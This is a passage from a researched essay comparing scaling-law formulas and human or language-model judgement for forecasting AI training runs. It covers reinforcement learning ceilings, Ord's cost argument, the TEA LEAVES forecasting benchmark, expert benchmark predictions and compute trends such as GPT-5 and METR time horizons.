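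These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate much less far than the pretraining forecasts, by factors of 2 and about 2.8, compared with about 333 for Marin's Delphi. The early data also came from the same run, so the forecasts didn't test whether results from a small model can predict those of a large one. A developer would have to complete half the run before making the 100,000-hour forecast.

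The method is more useful for comparing recipes, since a developer can stop each run early and extrapolate its curve. Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times and found that the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way. Single runs of two recipes therefore can't show which has the higher ceiling if the ceilings differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

### Why a short test can pick the wrong method

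Two hypothetical recipes both start at a pass rate of 20% and have a steepness of 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 60% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 28% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 58% |

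A developer that stopped both tests at 4,000 GPU-hours and chose the setup that was ahead would score eight points lower in the full run than with the other setup. Khatri and colleagues found that smaller batches did better early in training but larger ones later overtook them. Letting the model write longer answers also slowed progress at first but raised the level at which performance eventually plateaued.

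Calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a surprisingly large effect. One program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort it. Changing the loss function, the rule that turns rewards into updates, also raised the ceiling considerably. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts or whether to penalise long answers, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

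Whether a choice raises the ceiling apparently depends on the rest of the recipe and on the model, so a developer can't assume that someone else's result will carry over. When the team undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling. Even the extra precision made little difference there to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout.

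The forecasts also worked best for recipes that stayed stable. Some of the choices the team tested became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the stable part of a run does not predict that. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising, so a developer could have forecast the pass rate correctly and still been wrong about the benchmarks.

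### A straight line or an S-curve

Other researchers use a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over a limited range, this law can be impossible to distinguish from an S-curve. The slow recipe above has pass rates of 33%, 40% and 47% at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, and a line that rises by 6.7 points per doubling goes through all three. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the line gives 53% and the S-curve 52%, but at 128,000 the line gives 73% and the S-curve 59%.

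Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws, the straight line and the S-curve, to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The two fits were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also included 5,000 coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A forecaster had no good way to know in advance which pattern a run would follow. Both laws were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

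According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. This trend doesn't rule out the scores levelling off soon after the last reported step.

The forecast also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. More often, especially in mathematics, training raised the single-attempt success rate but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but lost some rare successes.

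### Forecasting from smaller models

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to building a ladder for reinforcement learning. They used chess because they could check every move against an engine or a known solution, and because small models can play it reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

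For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final puzzle score well. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The best division of compute changed with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. A developer could use such results to decide when to stop pretraining.

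Most of the runs ended before the curve flattened, so the researchers used the straight-line law instead of trying to estimate a ceiling. They also found the pattern in a language model trained on mathematical text, but tested only one size, 1 billion parameters. It is still uncertain whether a law from small models would hold for a large one trained on many kinds of task.

Some evidence from outside language models suggests that longer extrapolations are possible. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and forecast runs with up to 100 times as much compute. As with benchmarks, the choice of measure mattered. The forecasts worked much better for an Elo score, a rating of relative strength like those used in chess, than for the agent's average points. In Craftax, performance followed a clear overall trend,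 but the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

### Ord's argument about cost

Even a predictable gain may require too much compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning needs far larger increases in compute than pretraining does for the same improvement.

Ord starts from OpenAI's charts for o1, in which a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, which the model uses while answering, raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half the slope for inference, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later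 chart that includes o3 has a similar slope.

Ord uses earlier estimates that 100 times more pretraining compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. By the same conversion between inference and reinforcement learning, matching that gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, so another such step through reinforcement learning alone would be infeasible.

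Developers could ignore this while reinforcement learning used little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025.

The claim that the slope is half as steep is the best-supported part of the argument, although it comes from one company's charts, largely for one competition. The millionfold figure is much less certain because it combines two rough conversions, and a small error in either changes it enormously. If 100 times more pretraining were worth only 100 times more inference, the figure would be 10,000.

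Ord had linked the poor scaling of reinforcement learning to how little information a model gets from a single reward at the end of a long attempt. In the online discussion *how well does rl scale*, a commenter whom Ord calls Jacob pointed out a gap in this explanation. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient at every point, the whole curve would move to the right, and each further tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. The slope becomes shallower only if efficiency gets worse as training continues. Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite fit.

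Longer attempts could account for part of the difference. Ord pointed out that attempts by DeepSeek's R1 grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. Jacob guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and suggested controlling the length of attempts. That might lower the ceiling, since Khatri and colleagues found that longer answers raised it.

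Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning lets a model reach levels of performance that an earlier model couldn't reach however long it reasoned. Ord accepted that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that the developer pays for this reasoning every time someone uses the model. Others argued that developers may use most of their compute on reinforcement learning anyway, because some skills can't be learned from ordinary text and the supply of text is limited.

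Ord's slopes are a reasonable warning about budgets but a poor basis for forecasting a particular run. Khatri and colleagues raised a ceiling by nine points by changing the numerical precision, so a slope measured on one recipe may not hold for the next. The starting model also matters, because Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### The score that a pretraining budget makes attainable

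A developer can also look at what others have achieved from a similar starting point. Zhang, Jin and colleagues collected about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and added about 2,000 of their own in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed, then fitted an S-curve to these estimates. The table gives the result for 10^24 FLOP.

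| Benchmark | Attainable score | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Some early change |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Stable |

Zhang and colleagues tested the curve's stability by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the curve more often than intended, and it kept rising over time at the same pretraining compute. Pretrained models were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following, where post-training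 has more to add.

The evidence for this stability is limited. The later periods were only three months long and ended in March 2025, and the tests stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary. Because the boundary describes the best 2% of results from many teams, a developer with one recipe should usually expect to fall short of it.

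### What developers still settle by trial

If the starting model, problems and recipe are fixed, a developer can calculate roughly how the rest of a stable run will go on similar problems. The developer can also use pretraining loss to guess which of several checkpoints will respond best to reinforcement learning. There is no comparable formula for choosing the recipe or the problems. Khatri and colleagues found their recipe by comparing existing methods, extending the stable runs and usually preferring a higher performance ceiling to faster progress. They named as future work laws that cover model size, pretraining compute and the amount of training data, as well as tasks that take many steps of interaction.

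Which problems to train on may be the hardest choice to make by calculation. Cheng and colleagues found that adding 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the effect of training on how many CodeContests programming problems Qwen could solve when given many attempts. Researchers have to guess which mixture will help, train on it, and test the model on tasks outside the training set.

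Forecasters also need experience to know when to distrust a ceiling. A curve that levels off at 52% looks the same whether the model has reached its limit or a rounding error is stopping it from improving. A forecaster could fit the faulty run perfectly and correctly predict that more compute would barely help, without realizing that calculating one layer more precisely would fix the problem.

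## How judgement and formulas compare on the same forecasts

A fair comparison of judgement and formulas would use both to forecast the same result from the same information. People who argue about the two often compare a success of one with a failure of the other. Marin's forecast for Delphi and Tay's guesses at Reka concern different models, and there is no record of what Tay would have predicted for Delphi or what a ladder would have predicted for Reka. A few studies come close to a fair comparison, though each uses a substitute for the judgement, the formula or both.

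### A test on 682 training runs

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called TEA LEAVES from 682 real runs with public logs. It has 150 runs each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that 184 authors uploaded to Hugging Face. A forecaster gets the first 20% of a run's curve, the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code, then predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30% of the run to the end.

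The comparison included 11 language models and 8 other methods, most of which extend the curve. All were programs, so the results can't show whether experienced researchers would forecast the same runs better or worse. The language models stand in for human judgement because they can take account of a description and code, as a researcher would.

It is unclear how well AI models can substitute for human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best models probably now match superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, which draws on contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that professional forecasters are still ahead. Both concern general forecasting questions, and someone who is good at those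 may know little about training runs.

The curve fitters aren't scaling laws either, because they extend a run's own curve after training has begun.

Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with the simplest one, that nothing will change. Suppose a run's loss is 3.0 at the last point the forecaster sees and 2.6 at the point being forecast. Predicting no change gives an error of 0.40. A forecaster that predicts 2.5 has an error of 0.10, a quarter as large, so its *skill score* is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one worse than predicting no change scores below 0.

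The skill score for several runs is one minus the geometric mean of their error ratios. If a forecaster's error is 0.25 times that of the no-change forecast on one run and 1.5 times on another, the combined ratio is √(0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.61, and the skill score is 0.39. A forecaster who has half the no-change forecast's error on one run and double on another therefore scores zero.

The table shows the two strongest language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best curve fitter, LC-PFN. LC-PFN is a small neural network trained on artificial learning curves, and it takes only the numbers as input.

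| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Uploaded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

### Where the curve already contains the answer

Over pretraining and fine-tuning together, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62, meaning their errors were 34% and 38% of the error from predicting no change. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. The choice of curve fitter mattered much more, since a plain power law, probably the first thing a researcher would try, scored only 0.44.

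Adding the settings, description and code didn't reliably improve forecasts of these smooth loss curves. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.71 with only the numbers, the best result of any language model, and 0.65 when it also got the other information. Its best result therefore came from extrapolating the numbers, and is weak evidence that knowledge of training methods improves such forecasts.

The language models' main advantage was that they needed to see less of the run. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 100 runs, varying how much of each run the forecaster saw. In the table, an error of 1 equals the error from waiting until 20% of the run is complete and then assuming no further change.

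| Share of the run seen | LC-PFN | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.13 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

At 5% of the way through a run, LC-PFN's error was more than three times that of Claude Opus 5, but by the halfway point all three had about the same error. Something like judgement may therefore help a developer stop bad runs very early, though a program that uses no knowledge of the experiment will do as well if the developer can wait.

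The two approaches also did well on different runs. On the quarter of loss curves that LC-PFN forecast best, the two language models had errors 35% and 71% larger than LC-PFN's. On the other three quarters, their errors were 24% to 47% smaller. Using the better forecaster for each run would raise the skill score, but nobody yet has a rule for predicting which one that will be.

Zhao and colleagues also asked for forecasts before training began, which is the situation a ladder is designed for. GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 1.32 on the same scale and Claude Opus 5's was 1.57. Both models predicted the level of the loss poorly, doing worse than someone who waited for the first fifth of the run and assumed the loss would stay there.

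GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at ranking runs. In a separate test, it forecast five groups of 20 runs without seeing their curves. The correlation between its ranking of the final losses and the true ranking was between 0.61 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Those rankings could help a developer decide which recipes to try first, but the developer would still need small runs to find out what loss to expect.

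### Where a description helps

Reward curves from reinforcement learning are so noisy that the first 20% of a curve may show little of the upward trend. On these runs, LC-PFN scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.33 without the description and code, so they accounted for about a third of its lead.

This advantage also seems to shrink as a run goes on. In a smaller comparison, LC-PFN's error was 83% of the error from forecasting no change when it was given a fifth of each run, and 59% when it was given half. GPT-5.6 Sol's error stayed at about 69%. Khatri and colleagues also needed half of their longest run to forecast the rest.

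Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning, because it kept predicting improvement that didn't come. In about half of its forecasts, the predicted reward fell outside the range the run ever reached. It had an advantage, however, on 30 runs where the reward kept rising. Experienced researchers could easily have a similar bias, particularly about their own runs.

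A description can also explain an early curve that would otherwise be misleading. During warm-up, while the learning rate is still rising, the loss may be nearly flat even though the model has a lot left to learn. The extra information cut Claude Opus 5's error by 36% on pretraining runs where warm-up took up at least half of the visible curve, but raised it by 32% on the other pretraining runs.

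The clearest evidence that language models can predict a method's effect comes from 72 small runs that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves. Each model had 124 million parameters. In half of the runs, the code froze the embedding table partway through training, after the part of the curve that the forecasters saw, so the early curves gave no sign of the change.

The researchers then selected 36 pairs of runs that differed only in this change and asked which run would end with the lower loss. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, given a description of each run, were right about all 36 pairs. In separate forecasts of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

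A simple rule that the described change always makes things worse would also have been right 36 times out of 36. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another 72 runs, forming 36 pairs, in which the described change hurt in half of the pairs and helped in the other half. The rule now got half of the pairs right, while GPT-5.6 Sol again got all 36 and Claude Opus 5 got 35. Without the descriptions, neither model did better than chance.

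Even so, the helpful change only removed a handicap that the researchers had introduced. They had first tested eight possible changes to the ordinary recipe and found none that improved the loss by enough to use. Developers usually want to know whether a new idea will improve an already good recipe, where the effect is likely to be small. The experiment shows that language models can predict the direction of a large effect from a familiar kind of change, but not that they can pick out the next useful improvement.

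They were less reliable at judging how long to spend lowering the learning rate at the end of training, a subtler choice in the first set of runs. Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in 73% of 33 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 45%, about the same as picking whichever run was ahead at the time. In its separate forecasts, it predicted that a longer decline would raise the loss by about 0.09, but longer declines lowered the loss by 0.01 on average.

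In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested this knowledge without requiring a forecast. They showed nine models two complete curves and two sets of settings, and asked which settings had produced which curve. Five models were right 82% to 86% of the time, and three did no better than chance. When the researchers offered four possibilities instead of two, every model fell close to chance. The models seem able to compare two runs without being able to predict either curve precisely.

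### What past runs add

People who have trained many models can compare a new run with similar ones they remember. Zhao and colleagues imitated this with a database of 1,726 past runs. For each of 125 test runs, a search found the three past runs with the most similar settings, excluding any from the test run's own sweep. GPT-5.6 Sol then received the complete curves of those three runs along with the usual information.

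This cut its error on loss curves by 39%. The gain came from relevant experience, since adding three random runs cut the error by only 3%. Searching a database of 17 runs cut it by only about 10%, because the closest match was less similar. The comparisons also made some forecasts worse, and between 11% and 16% of forecasts ended up with more than twice their original error.

A curve fitter gained at least as much from past runs as GPT-5.6 Sol did. FT-PFN, a relative of LC-PFN that can take other runs into account, scored 0.29 on the main test's loss curves. With the same three past runs and their settings, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on pretraining and FT-PFN on fine-tuning. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the right past runs, whichever method uses them.

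Other results support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters on 918 past runs, which took about an hour on one chip. It predicted loss curves about as well as Claude Opus 5, although the researchers had seen some test scores before they settled on the training recipe. On 129 newer runs, mostly pretraining, a conventional statistical method trained on past runs scored 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the two large language models and 0.64 for LC-PFN.

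These figures fit Tay's account that much of his intuition came from experiments at Google. They also suggest that a developer that records every run, with its settings and code, can keep some of that experience when its researchers leave. The approach works less well for reinforcement learning, where the fine-tuned model did worse than predicting no change. Adding thousands of other public runs, nearly all from pretraining, didn't fix this.

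More effort helped less than more information. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could run code, fit curves and search the literature, their skill scores rose by at most 0.11 and sometimes fell, while each forecast cost roughly 2 to 18 times as much.

### From a forecast to a decision

Developers would mainly use such forecasts to decide which runs to give more compute. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten past pretraining sweeps, stopped every run at 20% and continued only the one that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. On average, the gap between the chosen run's loss and the best loss was within 1% of the sweep's range. Choosing the runs that were ahead at 20% did as well only when the top quarter or half of the runs continued, depending on the source of the sweeps. Following GPT-5.6 Sol would have saved 34% of the compute in one group of sweeps and 43% in the other.

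Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill score on the six sweeps from Marin but picked worse runs, which missed the best loss by 19% of the range on average. A forecaster that predicts every loss in a sweep too low by the same amount still ranks the runs correctly, so it can pick better than a more accurate forecaster that confuses the top two. Anyone choosing a forecaster to pick runs should therefore test how well it ranks them.

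Ten sweeps is also a very small sample, and the savings are calculated in hindsight. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than continuing whichever runs were currently leading. No language model beat that rule by a statistically significant margin in any group of sweeps.

### Where neither helps

No method reliably identified runs that were going to fail. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that eventually failed, for example because the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered, and matched each with two healthy ones. Given logs that ended 2% of the run's planned length before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. With logs that ended 10% before the failure, they did so 61% to 67% of the time. LC-PFN did no better than chance with either cutoff.

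These rates are too low for a useful alarm. The researchers next checked each run at several points and set the alarms to go off falsely for about one healthy run in five. A rule based on the same measurement that had defined many of the failures caught about half of all failures. Among the other methods, a statistical program that used features of the curve did best, catching 41%, and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36%.

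An experienced engineer might still do better, because the forecasters saw only logged numbers and text. Engineers can also inspect the training data, read the model's outputs and examine its weights. The team that trained OPT-175B relied on internal measurements that became abnormal before the loss did. The poor results are therefore better evidence of how little warning an ordinary log contains than of the limits of human judgement.

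Forecasts were also worse when records were sparse. In the runs uploaded to Hugging Face, each 2% of the visible curve was typically based on 7 measurements, compared with 59 in the main test sets. Claude Opus 5 had a skill score of 0.31 on these runs, while LC-PFN's fell to 0.07. The missing measurements and extra noise explain most of the decline, and fuller descriptions made hardly any difference. On the reinforcement learning runs in this group, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about as accurate as predicting no change.

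### Experts judging research ideas

People did take part in a study of an earlier decision, whether an idea is worth trying at all. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) presented pairs of research ideas with the same purpose, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks.

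The ideas and results came from conference papers. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and gave it a program that looks up related papers. They tested this system on 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the results could not have been in that data. They also recruited 25 human experts for comparison.

On pairs of ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the experts can't have been far above chance. Wen and colleagues checked whether the system was relying on superficial clues, such as which idea sounded more complicated, and found that it wasn't.

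This study is the most direct evidence against expert intuition, but neither side used a formula. It compared human judgement with judgement that a program had learned from thousands of earlier results. It also tested something different from what Tay or Wei describe. A person leading a training run usually knows the codebase, has seen recent experiments and can choose which questions to answer. The experts in the study judged other people's ideas, and authors had thought both ideas in each pair worth reporting in a paper, so obviously bad ideas were probably missing.

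The result gives developers a reason to record their experts' guesses. A researcher who is right 55% of the time could remember many successes and feel skilled. Over 100 recorded guesses, that researcher would get 55 right on average, but someone tossing a coin would get at least 55 right almost one time in five.

Collections of such comparisons are growing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards and used them to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model. Each question names the benchmark that will decide the result. This makes the question closer to the choice a developer faces, because an idea can help with mathematics and do nothing for code.

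### People forecasting benchmark scores

People have a longer record of forecasting how good AI systems in general will be by a certain date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a prediction platform, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

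The best score on MATH was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to take several years to pass 50%, and some observers thought even that was bold. A Google model scored 50.3% within the first year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that the first results were at the far high end of the forecasters' ranges, and that he and the experts he had talked to had also expected less. The forecasters were too optimistic about only one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

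The platform may have caused part of the error. A forecaster commented on *AI forecasting one year in* that Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter. The forecaster thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but probably not the MATH result. According to another comment, people had little data to work from, since the only published MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Neither had used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its working before it answers.

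The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. It reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress. But the panel's forecasts vary widely. On a set of very hard programming problems, a quarter of the superforecasters expect the best system to score at least 60% by 2030, well above the median forecast.

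People sometimes err in the other direction. A writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 for the end of 2025 and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. This is one person's record for one year, but it is a reason not to correct every forecast upwards.

These errors don't show how well people forecast a training run, because someone forecasting a run already knows its size, its recipe and usually its training text. Forecasting the best MATH score on a given date also requires guessing how much developers will spend, what methods they will invent and which of them will try hard at mathematics. A forecaster could predict every planned run perfectly and still underestimate the best score by a wide margin because somebody discovers chain-of-thought prompting.

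The errors also don't show that formulas would have done better. Forecasters were free to extend past trends, and some probably did. A scaling law fitted to GPT-2 and GPT-3 results without chain-of-thought would not have accounted for that discovery either.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares forecasts by people who have led large training runs with a scaling law's forecast for the same frontier run. A developer could do this at little extra cost, because it already employs the experts and pays for the smaller runs used to fit the scaling law. Several of the experts would write down their forecasts, with ranges, before seeing the scaling law's forecast, and the developer would publish both sets with the result.

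Asking about the final loss would be least useful, because a good ladder can already forecast it to within about 1%. It would be more useful to ask about benchmarks on which the small models still score at chance, the gain from reinforcement learning, and whether the run will need a restart. Experts claim an advantage on these questions, and a ladder helps little with them. One run wouldn't be enough to separate skill from luck, so the developer would have to keep a record of every forecast, including those that turned out wrong, over several generations of models.

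## What this means for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress over several years depend on training runs that nobody has planned yet. A forecaster who relies on scaling has to estimate how much compute those runs will use, what loss they will reach, which benchmark scores go with that loss, and what a model with those scores could do in practice. An error at any step carries over into the next.

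Epoch AI used a similar method in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. It extended current trends in compute, electric power and data, looked for bottlenecks that might stop them before 2030, and concluded that developers could probably overcome each one. It then estimated what this growth would mean for software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

### How the errors add up

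Forecasters have to estimate future compute mostly by judgement. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, but further growth depends on money, chips and electricity, and on what developers decide to do with them. A formula can predict the loss if the training recipe stays the same, but recipes seldom stay the same for several years. To predict benchmark scores from the loss, forecasters also have to choose a curve, and this method works well only for some benchmarks.

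The invented example from earlier sections roughly shows how the errors build up. Suppose today's largest run used 10^22 FLOP, and a forecaster wants to predict the benchmark score of the largest run in two years. If compute grows fivefold a year, that run will use 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, reach a loss of about 1.98 and score about 70%. But yearly growth could be from threefold to sevenfold, the predicted loss could be off by 1%, and the conversion from loss to score could be off by 4 points.

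| Step | How the forecaster gets it | Range for the score after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Judged from past growth and spending plans | 59% to 76% |
| Loss | Calculated, assuming the same recipe | 51% to 82% |
| Benchmark score | Calculated with a chosen curve | 47% to 86% |
| Real-world ability | Judged | No agreed formula |

The widest range assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the range is about 56% to 80%. The guess about compute contributes the most uncertainty, and a better ladder would not improve that guess.

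The table has no range for real-world ability because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning improves those most easily. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, added more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

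Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Naam looked at data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations had implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published any of the same quality.

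The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But METR estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The two figures have different baselines, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so a forecaster can't simply turn either one into a measure of ability.

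### How GPT-5 broke the pattern

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released just over five months earlier. A forecaster extrapolating from earlier GPT models would have expected GPT-5 to use about 100 times as much as GPT-4, because for several years OpenAI had increased training compute by about that factor with each whole-number generation.

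GPT-5 was nevertheless the better model. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. A forecaster who assumed that more training compute means a higher score would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI changed how it used its compute. Until about September 2024, developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training on most language models. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training at least as useful as extra pretraining, and it needed far less compute because it started from such a small base. Applying these methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, time and problems to train on than OpenAI had. Competitors were also putting pressure on the company, so it did as much post-training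 as it could on a smaller model. This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the scores well.

The forecast would have failed even if a pretraining scaling law had stayed perfectly accurate, because the forecaster used the wrong amount of compute and assumed that most of it would still go to pretraining.

Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold growth a year, the rate for the largest runs, they would have used about 56 times as much. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best ones.

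A forecast also depends on which compute the forecaster counts. Epoch AI's comparison covers only final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was on course to rise by about 80% in 2025, to about $9 billion, so a forecaster who tracked that figure would have seen no decline.

Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further growth would no longer be cheap. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of data or training problems prevented this. The forecast is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about OpenAI's strategy.

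### Forecasts that extend a trend

Many forecasters ignore compute and extrapolate a trend in the results of released models. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has called the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems.

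*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart, as updated in November 2026.

The ECI has also followed a fairly steady trend. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score among models released up to early August 2026, at 162.5. It came out ten months after GPT-5 and scored 12.5 points higher, a rate of about 15 points a year.

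Trends like these describe the field as a whole and are little help in predicting a single run. GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. At 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress. The trend continued because other models set new records, and a disappointing run doesn't lower a record. If five developers each have an independent 50% chance of matching the trend, there is a 97% chance that at least one will.

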